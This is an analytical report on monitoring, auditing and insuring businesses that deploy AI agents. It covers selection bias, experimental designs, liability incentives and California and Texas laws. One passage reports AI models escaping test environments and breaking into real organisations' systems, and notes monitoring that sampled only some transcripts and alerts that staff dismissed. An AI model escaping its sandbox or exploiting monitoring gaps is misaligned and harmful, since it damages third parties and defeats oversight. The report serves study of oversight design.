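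When a driver hits another car, the other driver knows about it and can make a claim. But a customer who gets the wrong answer from a bank's AI agent may just pay a fee they don't owe. If nobody claims, the mistake costs the insurer nothing, so the insurer has no financial reason to reward the bank for preventing it. Trout and colleagues note that insurers have no interest in diffuse harms to society, because nobody can sue over them. Monitoring tied to insurance might therefore attract deployers that are good at avoiding lawsuits, which aren't always the ones that do the least harm.

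A deployer's risk can change much faster than a driver's. Drivers had the device for up to five months and could keep the discount for years, which makes sense if driving habits change slowly. A bank can switch its agent to a new model overnight or give it permission to pay refunds. Trout and colleagues expect a deployer's risk to change significantly between the start of a policy and its renewal, so the insurer would have to keep monitoring. The average driver needed an expected gain of $93 to accept a few months of monitoring, and a deployer might want much more, relative to its premium, to accept it permanently.

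Driving data are also less revealing than an agent's logs, which can contain customers' conversations and details of how a business works. Trout and colleagues argue that much of the data on AI failures, such as how often an agent invents answers, is less sensitive than data on cyberattacks because it doesn't help attackers or identify anyone. This is a good argument for sharing summary figures, but a weaker one for sharing the structure of an agent's instructions and the order of its tool calls, which are also on their list of signals and could help a competitor or an attacker. A law firm with a reliable agent might refuse to share this information, while a careless retailer with few secrets might agree.

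Finally, a deployer can move to a system that no outsider monitors. Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with suitable computers can run these "open-weight" models privately. No model provider then sees the tool calls or has a usage record to pass to an insurer. A hospital might do this to keep patients' records in the building, but it is also an obvious option for someone a trusted-access programme has rejected.

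The 80% market share covers only models that businesses reach through an API, so it doesn't show how many deployers run their own models. An insurer could ask these deployers to supply their own logs, but they would control the record, like a driver who decides when to turn on the insurer's phone app.

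## Would monitoring change how AI deployers behave?

Nobody appears to have measured whether AI deployers behave more safely once an outsider starts monitoring them. The closest evidence comes from AI developers that let government testers examine their systems and then fixed what the testers found. For deployers, there are a few individual cases, surveys of staff and arguments about what a sensible firm would do.

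### Outside tests that led to fixes

Brundage and colleagues cite work by America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute as evidence that outsiders find faults that developers then fix. These government bodies test companies' systems by agreement. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites and other software on a customer's behalf. A skilled attacker could have used them to take control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the customer on other websites. OpenAI fixed both flaws within one business day.

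The British institute began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, and its work led to more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded to some by changing its products and to others by changing how it enforced its rules or retraining the programs that detect misuse. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company patched several weaknesses and redesigned its safeguards after one finding.

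The companies might have found these faults without CAISI, but OpenAI's pre-launch checks had missed the two in ChatGPT Agent, which was already on the market when CAISI attacked it. CAISI itself at first thought nobody could exploit them, and learned otherwise only after more work. OpenAI says outside experts help it spot issues it "might otherwise miss", though it has an interest in praising a partnership it chose to join.

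The fixes may also have prevented fewer incidents than their number suggests. OpenAI gave the British testers internal information and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. It acknowledges that real attackers, who lack this help, would have had much more trouble finding some of the faults. We can't tell how many of the faults would have remained without testing, because no comparable developer refused it.

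Developers can change the model or its safeguards, which most deployers can't. A bank that learns its agent is easy to trick could restrict what the agent may do or switch to another supplier, but it would have to wait for the developer to fix the model. Brundage and colleagues explicitly exclude companies that only deploy AI from their audit proposals.

Twitter was in a better position because it had built the system it was using. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes how the company stopped using an automatic cropping program for most image previews after outsiders scrutinized bias in the results. Twitter clearly changed its own deployment, but anyone could see how it had cropped a picture, whereas usually only the customer sees what a bank's agent writes.

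Deployers' promises to change after an audit are easier to find than evidence that they did. *AI auditing* (2024), a review of past audits, reports that Google used some of the findings from an audit of its celebrity-recognition product. Facebook promised a new advertising system after a civil rights audit, but the review found no information on whether it had made the changes. Most AI audits are internal, so the public cases may overrepresent audits that ended well.

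### What a deployer might do differently

Monitoring could change a deployer's behavior by revealing faults, making staff expect consequences, changing contracts or insurance premiums, or creating evidence that could be used in court.

A bank that read its agent's logs might notice that the agent gives vague advice whenever it reaches its limit on lookups, and raise the limit. The government tests suggest that companies often fix faults once they know about them. But somebody has to read the logs, as Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) illustrates. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and reached another company's systems. Two days later, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs and suspended its cybersecurity tests. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest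 from April, in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems.

Anthropic had been storing the transcripts all along, but it admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had generally run automated checks on only a sample of them. It has since added a program that blocks suspicious actions during a test and alerts a person. Alerts can also fail. Anthropic found that staff reviewing its training environments had wrongly dismissed some automated warnings.

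A rival's disclosure prompted the review, which no outside monitor had requested. Openness at one company can therefore improve conduct at another.

Staff may also take more care because they expect somebody to notice. A product manager might test the bank's agent on more questions about overdraft fees if an auditor will ask for the results. Brundage and colleagues suggest, but do not claim to have found, that developers may invest in safeguards earlier when they expect an outside review.

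In an experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), individual workers gave an answer and could then switch to an AI's recommendation. They switched in about 30.5% of cases normally, but in only 26.2% when their reliance on AI was visible. They had reason to worry about how this looked, because workers who evaluated others penalised three extra accepted recommendations slightly more than one wrong answer.

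Visibility changed behaviour in this experiment, but ignoring AI advice is safer only when the advice is bad. A bank that recorded how often each employee accepted its AI agent's decisions might encourage staff to overrule correct ones.

Contracts and premiums could reward particular precautions. The bank might make staff approve large refunds because its insurer charges less if they do, or choose a model whose developer has passed an outside audit. Brundage and colleagues expect insurers to offer better terms for audited models. There are no figures yet on how AI deployers respond to such offers, and the favourable figures from cyber insurance may largely reflect which firms buy it. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed AI adoption because of possible errors and malfunctions. This suggests that deployers respond to the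 prospect of losses, though a small discount might have little effect.

### Records that can help or hurt in court

A bank that expects to defend itself in court has a reason to keep good records. Brundage and colleagues argue that a credible audit can help an organisation show that it took reasonable care when it decided to deploy an AI system. The bank might therefore document its tests, record who approved the launch and keep the system's logs for longer.

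The same records could also prove that the bank was at fault. Suppose two banks each receive 100 complaints a year about their agents, and each complaint is for £1,000. A bank without logs settles every complaint for £500, because neither side can prove what happened. A bank with logs pays £1,000 when its agent was wrong and nothing when its agent was right.

| | Complaints in which the agent was wrong | Yearly cost without logs | Yearly cost with logs |
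|---|---|---|---|
| Careful bank | 20 | £50,000 | £20,000 |
| Error-prone bank | 80 | £50,000 | £80,000 |

Logs save the careful bank £30,000 and cost the error-prone bank the same amount. Liability would thus encourage careful banks to keep records and discourage error-prone banks, which need them most. The error-prone bank might record less detail, delete its logs sooner or ask consultants not to put their findings in writing. It would also lose its best means of finding and fixing its errors.

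No study seems to have measured how often AI deployers change their behavior when monitored. Brundage and colleagues raise a related concern that developers may obscure safety problems because incident reports attract hostile press coverage. Outside assessors may also soften their conclusions to avoid losing access to a developer's future models.

Trout and colleagues want insurers to encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim. A bank that couldn't reconstruct what its agent had done would then have trouble getting paid, so even an error-prone bank would have a reason to keep logs. A bank with no insurance for its agent wouldn't have this incentive.

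American medicine offers a hopeful precedent for sharing records despite the risk of lawsuits. Trout and colleagues credit the Closed Claims Project, which pooled data on malpractice claims, with best practices that helped to reduce deaths sharply. As its name suggests, the project used claims that were already closed, so sharing them was less likely to cause new legal trouble. A database of settled claims against AI deployers might have the same advantage, but it would miss errors that customers never noticed.

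### Enrolling only the safest deployments

A firm can join a monitoring programme without enrolling its riskiest deployments. Suppose an auditor examined all ten of a firm's AI deployments last year and counted 50 incidents. This year the firm joins a programme that lets it choose which deployments to enrol, and it picks the six safest. Each of the ten is as risky as it was last year.

| | Deployments | Incidents a year | Incidents per deployment |
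|---|---|---|---|
| Whole firm | 10 | 50 | 5 |
| Enrolled | 6 | 12 | 2 |
| Left out | 4 | 38 | 9.5 |

The firm's monitored incident rate has fallen by 60%, from 5 to 2, but the firm still has 50 incidents a year. If the programme published only the monitored rate, the firm would seem to have improved a lot.

The programme might also prevent some incidents. If monitoring prevented a quarter of those in the six enrolled deployments, there would be 3 fewer. The monitored rate would then be 1.5 incidents per deployment, 70% lower than last year's figure, but the firm's total would have fallen by only 6%, to 47. Preventing a quarter of the incidents in the other four deployments would have avoided 9 or 10.

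The firm could get the same monitored rate without preventing any incidents. Suppose one enrolled agent has 3 incidents a year, all of them mistaken refunds, and the firm moves refunds to an agent outside the programme that makes the same mistakes. The enrolled deployments now have 9 incidents instead of 12, and their rate is again 1.5, but the firm still has 50 in total. An outsider would need to see the incidents in all ten deployments to tell this apart from a real improvement.

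How often deployers enrol selectively is unknown, but developers can also take part in voluntary testing for some models and not others. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic kept Claude Mythos 5.1 out of the British institute's pre-release tests, although the company had cooperated closely on earlier models. The institute therefore couldn't find faults in time for Anthropic to change the safeguards before launch. Anthropic wasn't necessarily hiding anything, since only selected American organisations could use the model at the time.

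### Improving only what is scored

The owner of an enrolled system may fix only the faults that auditors measure. In *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) looked for this pattern in commercial software that estimates people's gender and age from photographs. Earlier published audits had measured errors in gender classification by Microsoft's and Amazon's products, and both companies had then released new versions. Clarifai had not been through such an audit.

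Raji and colleagues tested all three products on photographs of 80 celebrities, divided into darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. The table shows the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between the groups with the best and worst results.

| | Gap in classifying gender | Gap in estimating age |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.25 | 29.47 |
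| Amazon | 0.50 | 29.10 |
| Clarifai | 19.10 | 11.21 |

Microsoft and Amazon had almost no gap on the task earlier audits had scored, but gaps of about 29 points on age. Raji and colleagues suggest that audits may encourage companies to fix only the problems auditors publicly measure.

Part of the contrast may come from how difficult the tasks are. Microsoft and Amazon were more than 99% accurate on gender, which leaves almost no room for a gap, but only 74% and 58% accurate on age. Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because Clarifai was the least accurate on age and had the smallest gap. But the study had no earlier results for age, so it can't show whether the two audited companies had neglected that task or had improved from an even worse level.

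The earlier audits were also not voluntary, and they concerned developers, not deployers. Still, a deployer could respond in the same way, as some lorry drivers obeyed the limits on their hours but drove less safely. If an auditor counts the answers that a bank's agent invents, the bank could improve its score by making the agent refuse more questions, including ones it would have answered correctly.

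Examining how a firm works, as well as its results, may help change its behavior. Raji and colleagues cite research from Australia and Malaysia in which tax auditors examined companies' internal practices, not just their financial documents, and the companies later paid more tax. For an AI deployer, the equivalent would be asking how staff find and correct errors that no test covers.

### Work that moves to unapproved tools

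Employees can also use AI tools that their employer doesn't know about, which researchers call "shadow AI". The best survey evidence on it is in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a study by the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG. According to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*, the study covered more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries, 58% of whom intentionally used AI at work.

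*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) summarises the survey, in which 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their organisation's policies and 61% had avoided revealing when they used it. Free public tools were more common than employer-supplied ones, at 70% against 42%.

Surveys for technology vendors, which may profit from concern about the problem, give similar or higher figures. In a Ricoh survey, half of workers used unapproved tools every month (Hale, 2026, *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever*). In a PagerDuty survey, two-thirds of office workers admitted to secretly using banned tools (Udinmwen, 2026, *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly*).

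These surveys show that unapproved use is common, but not that monitoring causes it. Some employees may use a public chatbot because it works better than the approved tool, or because their employer hasn't supplied one. Others may not realise their use is unapproved. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), which studies critical infrastructure, points out that AI features built into ordinary business software can also reduce what an organisation can see and audit.

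Monitoring could plausibly make the problem worse. Woollacott (2026), in *Workers are so keen on using AI at work*, reports a Deloitte survey in which many workers kept their AI use secret because they worried that managers would think AI could do their jobs. People with that worry have a reason to avoid a tool that records every use. Participants in the experiment on visible AI reliance used less AI advice, which suggests that such concerns affect what people do, but an employee with a phone could keep using just as much and hide it. Nobody seems to have compared unapproved use in the same workplaces before and after monitoring began.

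If staff did move risky work to personal accounts, a monitoring programme would record fewer incidents while the bank could no longer see what its employees were doing with customers' data. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites a 2025 study by IBM, which sells security products. One in five organisations in the study had suffered a data breach because of unapproved AI, and breaches cost an average of $670,000 more at organisations that used a lot of it. Those organisations may also have had weaker security in other ways, so the tools may not account for the whole difference.

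## How can selection be told apart from a real effect?

Comparing members with non-members can be misleading. *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?* (Jones, Molitor and Reif, 2019) evaluated a workplace health programme at the University of Illinois through a randomised trial, and also by comparing employees who joined with those who didn't, as most earlier studies of such programmes had done. The simple comparison suggested that joining cut an employee's medical spending by $137 a month, but the trial found no saving.

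### One programme, two answers

In July 2016 the researchers invited 12,459 university employees to join the study, and 4,834 enrolled by completing a survey. A lottery put 3,300 of them in a treatment group, which could join the health programme, and the other 1,534 in a control group, which could not. The programme offered a health screening, a lifestyle questionnaire, and activities such as tai chi and weight-management classes, along with paid time off and rewards of up to $350 in the first year. The joiners were the 56% of the treatment group who completed the screening and the questionnaire.

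The simple comparison was between the joiners and the rest of the treatment group. The trial instead compared the whole treatment group, including people who never joined, with the whole control group. The treatment group spent $10.80 more per person per month. If the programme affected only the people who joined, they account for the whole difference, which works out to $17.70 a month per joiner.

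| First-year outcome | Joiners compared with non-joiners | Randomised trial |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly medical spending | −$137 | +$18 |
| Monthly medical spending, adjusted for other differences | −$104 | +$52 |
| Campus gym visits a year | +3.5 | −0.1 |
| Took part in a local running event | +5.9 points | +0.3 points |
| Had ever had a health screening | +7.3 points | +6.0 points |

Only the last row shows a statistically significant effect in the trial. The trial's spending figures are imprecise. The adjusted one is compatible with anything from a saving of about $64 a month to an increase of about $169, so a modest saving is possible, but one of $104 is very unlikely. NBER's *Illinois Workplace Wellness* reports similar results after two years, with no significant effects on physical measurements, diagnoses or use of health care, although people in the treatment group were more likely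 to have a regular doctor.

In the 13 months before the study, the joiners had already spent $115 a month less on medical care than the non-joiners, and they had also gone to the gym more. This was advantageous selection, but it wasn't simply the healthiest people signing up, because joiners were less likely to have very large medical bills and also less likely to have none.

Jones and colleagues ruled out 94 of 112 earlier estimates of how workplace wellness programmes affect medical spending and sick leave. Selection can't explain all 94, because they include 21 of the 22 estimates from randomised trials. The researchers suspect that studies finding large benefits were more likely to be published.

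### Splitting the gap

Let *J* be the joiners' average outcome, *N* the non-joiners' average, and *m*, as before, what the joiners would have averaged without the programme. Then

*J* − *N* = (*J* − *m*) + (*m* − *N*)

The observed gap equals the effect on participants plus the difference that would have existed anyway. At Illinois, the simple comparison gives a gap of −137 and the trial gives an effect of 18, so the difference that would have existed anyway is −137 − 18 = −155.

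Researchers without a trial usually try to remove selection bias by comparing people who look alike. Jones and colleagues adjusted for age, pay, smoking, chronic illness, earlier medical spending and many other factors, but their comparison of joiners with non-joiners still showed a saving of $104. Joiners evidently differed in ways that even these unusually detailed records didn't capture.

That result bears on a recommendation by Tong and colleagues, who considered how to measure the effect of telematics insurance on young British drivers. They preferred matching similar drivers with and without telematics to running a randomised trial, which they expected to be slow and expensive. They also noted that researchers might have to pay for the drivers' insurance, which would weaken the financial incentive being tested, and that people who volunteer for trials may be unusual. The last objection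 applies to Illinois too, where employees who ignored the invitation had been spending $579 a month, compared with about $480 for those who enrolled. But matching doesn't solve that problem either, and it leaves the hidden differences between joiners and non-joiners in place.

### Designs for a monitoring programme

A programme for AI deployers could estimate *m* in several ways. Suppose again that members have 6 incidents per 1,000 deployments and non-members have 10.

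An auditor could measure incident rates before monitoring starts, both for applicants and for some deployers that declined to apply. If the applicants had 8 incidents per 1,000 and the others had 10, the selection effect was 2 per 1,000. If the applicants' rate then fell to 6 after they joined while the others' rate stayed at 10, monitoring accounts for the drop of 2, as long as both rates would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

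In the Illinois study, subtracting the earlier spending gap of $115 from the later gap of $137 gives an estimated saving of about $22, which is much closer to the trial's estimate. But the statistical adjustment, which could also use data on earlier spending, gave an estimate of $104. Without the trial, nobody could have known which of the two to believe.

Timing can also make an audit before enrolment a misleading baseline. A bank that applies after an unusually bad year will probably have a better one next, with or without monitoring. Tong and colleagues suspect that this exaggerated the benefits in several telematics studies, because fleets may have installed the devices after a run of accidents. A bank might also fix problems with its agent just before the auditor arrives, in which case the audit would miss part of the improvement. Model providers' usage records could help because they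 start before the bank thought of applying, though they rarely show whether an answer was right.

Staggered start dates remove the need to compare volunteers with decliners. The programme accepts every applicant, but a lottery decides which start in January and which in July. All of them volunteered, so if the January group has 6 incidents per 1,000 in the spring and the waiting group has 8, the difference of 2 is the monitoring effect. The comparison lasts only until July, and it will understate the effect if waiting deployers prepare early. The lottery is essential because the applicants keenest to go first might differ from the rest in other ways.

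Jin and Vasserman separated selection from the effect of monitoring among drivers by looking at what happened after monitoring stopped. An AI programme could pause monitoring for randomly chosen members and see whether their incidents rose. It would need to keep counting incidents during the pause. The car insurer still received claims after the device was removed, but a programme that learned about incidents only from members' logs could not count them once it stopped collecting those logs.

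Random audits of non-members measure *N* properly, using the same auditor and tests that members face. They show how dangerous the unmonitored pool is, but they don't measure *m*, so they can't separate selection from monitoring unless somebody also audited the members before they joined. Refusals also make the results uncertain. If an auditor picks 200 non-members, 160 agree, and 24 of those have a serious fault, the rate appears to be 15%. But the true rate could be anywhere from 12%, if none of the 40 that refused has a fault, to 32%, if all of them do. A regulator with the power to require audits would get a much better estimate.

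A lending experiment suggests a cleverer design. In *Observing Unobservables*, Karlan and Zinman randomised the interest rates in 58,000 letters from a South African lender. After more than 4,000 people had accepted, they randomly gave some of them a lower rate than they had been offered. Comparing borrowers who accepted the same offer but paid different rates shows how the rate affects behaviour. Comparing borrowers who accepted different offers but paid the same rate shows how the offer affects who borrows.

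A monitoring programme could invite some deployers to share full logs and others to send only a short annual report. It would then tell a random half of those that accepted full sharing that they only need to send the short report. Comparing the two halves would give the effect of full monitoring. Comparing the excused half with the deployers that accepted the short-report offer would show what kind of deployer each offer attracts. As with the loans, the unexpected change relaxes the terms, so no deployer has reason to feel cheated.

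### Inviting deployers at random

The simplest experiment randomises only the invitation to join. For example, a regulator could choose 100 of 200 deployers by lottery and offer them a subsidy for joining. The other 100 could still join at their own expense.

| | Offered the subsidy | Not offered it |
|---|---|---|
| Deployers | 100 | 100 |
| Members | 40 | 10 |
| Incidents in a year | 940 | 1,000 |
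| Average per deployer | 9.4 | 10.0 |

The lottery made the two halves alike, so about 10 deployers in the subsidised half would have joined anyway. The subsidy brought in the other 30. If it affected only them, they account for all 60 of the missing incidents, or 2 each:

(9.4 − 10.0) / (0.4 − 0.1) = −0.6 / 0.3 = −2

The regulator never has to compare members with non-members, so it doesn't matter that they differ. The calculation does rest on four other assumptions.

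The offer must affect incidents only by getting deployers to join. A bank that used the subsidy to hire a tester would break this rule, since the tester would prevent incidents even without monitoring. Similarly, in the Illinois trial, simply being offered the programme may have improved people's opinion of management. People in the treatment group were more likely to think that management cared about health and safety, but joiners were no more likely to think so than non-joiners.

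The offer must not cause any deployer to stay out, as it might if a deployer thought a subsidy came with conditions. One deployer's membership must not affect another's incidents, which could happen if members passed on what they learned. At Illinois, only 3% of the control group said they had discussed the programme with colleagues, compared with 44% of the treatment group. The regulator must also count incidents the same way for every deployer.

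Even if all four assumptions hold, 200 deployers are too few. Yearly incident counts vary by chance, and with an average of about 10 per deployer, the estimate of −2 would have a margin of error of about 2.9 in either direction, so it would be compatible with no effect. A reliable test would need at least 420 deployers in each half. About 35 in each half would be enough if everyone offered the subsidy joined and nobody else did, so most of the larger sample is needed because some offers don't change whether a deployer joins.

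### The deployers that an offer brings in

The −2 applies to marginal entrants, the 30 deployers that joined only because of the subsidy. It doesn't describe the 10 that would have joined anyway or the 60 that refused. A regulator deciding whether to pay for a subsidy mainly needs to know about the deployers the subsidy would bring in. *Treatment effects at the margin* (2025) makes this argument for any programme meant to encourage people to take part.

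Judging the subsidy by the first volunteers could lead to a bad decision. Suppose monitoring prevents only half an incident a year at each of the 10 keen deployers, because they were already careful, but would prevent two a year at each of the next 30. A regulator that assumed the same effect for both groups would expect the subsidy to prevent 15 incidents a year among the next 30, instead of 60. The regulator could also overestimate the benefit, since the hospital units with good hand hygiene gained more from monitoring than those with poor hygiene.

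Economists describe this in terms of resistance to joining, which outsiders can't observe directly. *Marginal Interventional Effects* (2022) explains how Heckman and Vytlacil calculate the effect of a policy change by averaging over people with different levels of resistance, giving weight to those whose choice the policy changes. A small subsidy brings in only deployers that were nearly willing to join, while a larger one also brings in more reluctant deployers, for which monitoring may have a larger or smaller effect.

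The type of offer, as well as its size, affects which deployers opt in. *Identification and Estimation of Unconditional Policy Effects of an Endogenous Binary Treatment* (2020) shows that different policies draw in different marginal entrants and therefore have different effects. Free logging software and legal protection, for example, would attract different deployers, so a trial of one would poorly predict the effect of the other. Jones and colleagues randomly set the reward for the health screening and questionnaire at $0, $100 or $200. A regulator could vary its offers in the same way.

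### When serious incidents are rare

Ten incidents a year per deployer would have to include minor ones, such as misquoted fees. Serious incidents are much harder to study. Suppose that 1% of deployers have one each year and that monitoring cuts this to 0.7%, about the same proportional fall as among Jin and Vasserman's drivers. The usual formula for the number of deployers needed in each group is

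*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ is 0.01 and *p*₂ is 0.007. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, meaning that a study of useless monitoring would find a difference by chance one time in twenty. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting the fall if it is real, at 80%. The formula gives about 14,700 deployers in each group. Even with groups that large, the conclusion would rest on about 147 incidents in one group and 103 in the other.

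The figure of 14,700 deployers in each group assumes that everyone in one group is monitored and nobody in the other is. If deployers were invited at random and take-up was the same as before, only 30% of the invited group would start being monitored, so the group's rate would fall from 1% to just 0.91%. Detecting that would take about 183,000 deployers in each group. Five years of full monitoring would reduce the 14,700 to about 3,000, but few deployers will be using the same model, or even the same agent, by then.

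Tong and colleagues suggest near-accidents as an alternative measure for drivers. For a bank's agent, a near miss might be a mistaken £5,000 refund that an employee stops at the approval stage. If 20% of deployers had a near miss each year and monitoring cut that to 14%, the same proportional fall, a study would need only about 610 deployers in each group.

The substitute measure is useful only if it rises and falls with serious incidents. A bank that removed the approval stage would stop having near misses of this kind, because the refunds would go straight through. Likewise, electronic logs in American lorries reduced violations of working-hour limits, but crashes did not clearly fall.

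Test results avoid some of these problems. An auditor could pose as a customer and ask every bank's agent the same 200 questions about fees, whether or not the bank was a member. This would produce a lot of data quickly and wouldn't depend on anyone's logs. But it would miss mistakes that occur only with real accounts, and banks that knew the questions could prepare for them.

### Monitored firms find more incidents

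A successful programme can look harmful because new members notice more of their incidents. Suppose the 30 marginal entrants would each have had 10 incidents a year without monitoring and noticed half of them. As members, they each have 8 a year and notice 90%. Recorded incidents per deployer therefore rise from 5 to 7.2 a year, so a regulator relying on these reports would conclude that monitoring caused 2.2 extra incidents at each deployer, when it prevented 2.

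Assigning monitoring by lottery makes the monitored and unmonitored deployers alike, but doesn't remove differences in how they keep records. Jones and colleagues largely avoided this problem at Illinois by using insurance claims, gym entry records and published race results, which covered joiners and non-joiners in the same way. For AI deployers, the nearest equivalents are customers' complaints to an ombudsman, court claims and tests by an outside auditor. Complaints and claims still miss errors that nobody notices.

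A regulator could also measure what share of mistakes each group reports, for example by having an auditor plant 100 known mistakes in test accounts and count how many the deployers report. If members report 90 and non-members 50, dividing the recorded incidents by those shares gives the true figures, 7.2/0.9 = 8 for members and 5/0.5 = 10 for non-members. This works only if the planted mistakes are about as hard to spot as real ones and deployers report real ones just as readily. A member that fears losing its discount may report every harmless test error but not a mistake that cost a customer money.

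## What would bring risky deployers in?

To get the riskiest deployers monitored, a regulator or insurer could pay members more, enrol everyone who doesn't object, charge those that stay out, buy only from members, protect members from lawsuits, or make monitoring compulsory. These measures would bring in different deployers and impose costs on different people. In the five-bank model, a reward of 35 brought in only deployers 1 and 2, which account for 3 of the 15 points of risk. The table shows invented changes to that offer, with amounts in thousands of pounds a year.

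| Change to the offer | Who joins | Points of risk monitored | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2 | 3 | Programme pays 70 in rewards |
| Reward rises to 61 | All | 15 | Programme pays 305 |
| Programme enrols everyone, and leaving costs 6 in paperwork | 1, 2, 3 | 6 | Programme pays 105, deployers 4 and 5 pay 12 to leave |
| Non-members pay a charge of 20 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 10 | Programme pays 140, deployer 5 pays 20 |
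| Members can win a contract worth 40 to deployers 2 and 5 | 1, 2, 5 | 8 | Programme pays 105 |
| Members get legal protection worth 12 per point of risk | All | 15 | Programme pays 175, injured customers lose 180 |
| Monitoring becomes compulsory, with no reward | All | 15 | Deployers bear 200 |

The legal protection row assumes that injured customers lose whatever members save.

### Bigger rewards, defaults and charges

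A larger reward gets expensive because every member receives it. Raising it from 50 to 60 brings in deployer 5, but the other four banks also get an extra 10 each, so adding the last bank costs 60 plus 40, or 100. Offering the extra money only to deployer 5 would be cheaper, but it would pay a bank for being risky. OpenAI's $1 billion in credits for cyber defenders is a real example of a large reward, though there are no figures on who took it up because of the money. In Jin and Vasserman's simulation of drivers, even a much larger discount left most of the market unmonitored.

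Enrolment by default works on deployers that are close to indifferent about joining. British small companies were in a similar position when audits became optional, and two-thirds kept theirs. No AI scheme seems to enrol deployers by default yet. The closest is the plan by Trout and colleagues for model providers to pass usage records to insurers. A provider could do this unless the deployer, such as a bank, objected. A bank with a bad record would probably object, but the insurer would know that it had objected.

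Charging non-members affects the choice to join as much as raising the reward by the same amount, but costs the programme less. Insurers can also refuse cover altogether. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reports that cyber insurers often require firms to use multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login). An AI insurer could similarly refuse to cover deployers that won't share their logs.

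That threat is weak if a rival insurer asks for less, or if the deployer's ordinary policy already covers AI because it doesn't mention it. Trout and colleagues suggest that regulators encourage or direct insurers to end this silent coverage by a set date. Some deployers would then buy explicit cover and accept its conditions, but others would go without it and might be unable to compensate the people they harm.

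### Buying only from members

A purchasing rule that requires monitoring attracts deployers that want the customer's business, whether or not those deployers are safe. Government contracts were the most common main reason for getting a Cyber Essentials certificate. Brundage and colleagues want governments to include audits of the most advanced AI in their purchasing rules, with the strictest requirements in areas such as health and defence. Private buyers could do the same. According to Citizen Portal, a witness at an Ohio committee hearing expected schools and health-care purchasers to be early users of independent verification.

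In the table, the contract brings in deployer 5 but not deployers 3 and 4, which have nothing to sell to the government. A hospital's purchasing rule could likewise bring in a careless supplier of medical chatbots without affecting an equally careless bank. Small suppliers might find an audit too expensive and stop bidding, which would leave the hospital with less choice.

### Protecting members from lawsuits

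Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes the bargain behind several American proposals, in which a company that opts into certification by an independent organisation gets protection from some legal liability. As in the five-bank model, this protection can attract riskier deployers, but it can also make them careless.

Suppose customers' claims cost a careful bank £20,000 a year and an error-prone bank £80,000, and certification costs £30,000. The table shows what each bank gains by joining under three kinds of protection. The last column shows how much an error-prone member would save by halving its errors.

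| Protection for members | Share of claims it defeats | Careful bank's gain | Error-prone bank's gain | Saving from halving errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity | 100% | −£10,000 | £50,000 | £0 |
| Presumption of reasonable care | 50% | −£20,000 | £10,000 | £20,000 |
| Audit counts as evidence | 10% | −£28,000 | −£22,000 | £36,000 |

The error-prone bank joins if it is offered immunity or the presumption, while the careful bank never joins. Suppose a new safeguard then becomes available that would halve the error-prone bank's claims for £25,000 a year. Outside the programme, the safeguard would save the bank £40,000 in claims, so the bank would buy it. As a member with immunity or the presumption, the bank would save less than the safeguard costs.

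A strict certifier could solve this by making the safeguard a condition of membership. With immunity, the error-prone bank would stay, because certification and the safeguard would cost it £55,000 a year, while leaving would cost it £65,000 for the safeguard and the remaining claims. With only the presumption, membership would cost £75,000, so the bank would leave. Strong protection therefore lets a certifier demand more, but if the certifier is lax, customers lose their right to compensation without getting any extra safety.

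### What the state laws offer now

California's SB 813 began near the top of that table and ended near the bottom. The March 2025 version let a company defeat a claim for injury or property damage by showing that the AI system had a valid certificate at the time, unless the claim was for intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee warned in *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) that immunity discourages care and makes injured people absorb losses they didn't cause. The committee also noted that the bill's sponsor, a group called Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifiers.

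A later version of SB 813 gave certified developers a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, so a court would assume they had been careful unless the claimant proved otherwise. A bank that only deployed another company's system apparently would not have benefited. The presumption was gone by January 2026, according to the version history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version of SB 813 on 9 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no company has to undergo an audit to develop, deploy or operate AI. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This applies to deployers as well as developers, but it is a small reward for a company that fears lawsuits. The state has until 1 January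 2028 to set the criteria for official verification organisations, so nobody will know for some time which companies use these organisations.

Texas rewards companies for finding their own violations. Its AI law, which has applied to developers and deployers since January 2026, bans, among other things, deploying AI with the intent to encourage self-harm or discriminate unlawfully. Under the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code*, only state authorities can enforce the law, and the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. A violation that can't be fixed carries a penalty of $80,000 to $200,000.

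A company escapes liability if it discovers the violation through testing, feedback from others or following state guidelines. An internal review also counts if the company substantially complies with a recognised framework for managing AI risk, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Morgan Lewis' *Texas Joins the Emerging Landscape of State Level AI Governance* (2025) lists compliance with the NIST framework as a separate defence. The code's wording doesn't clearly support this, because it protects a company that discovers a violation through an internal review. On the stricter reading, a company that adopts the framework but never looks for problems gets no protection.

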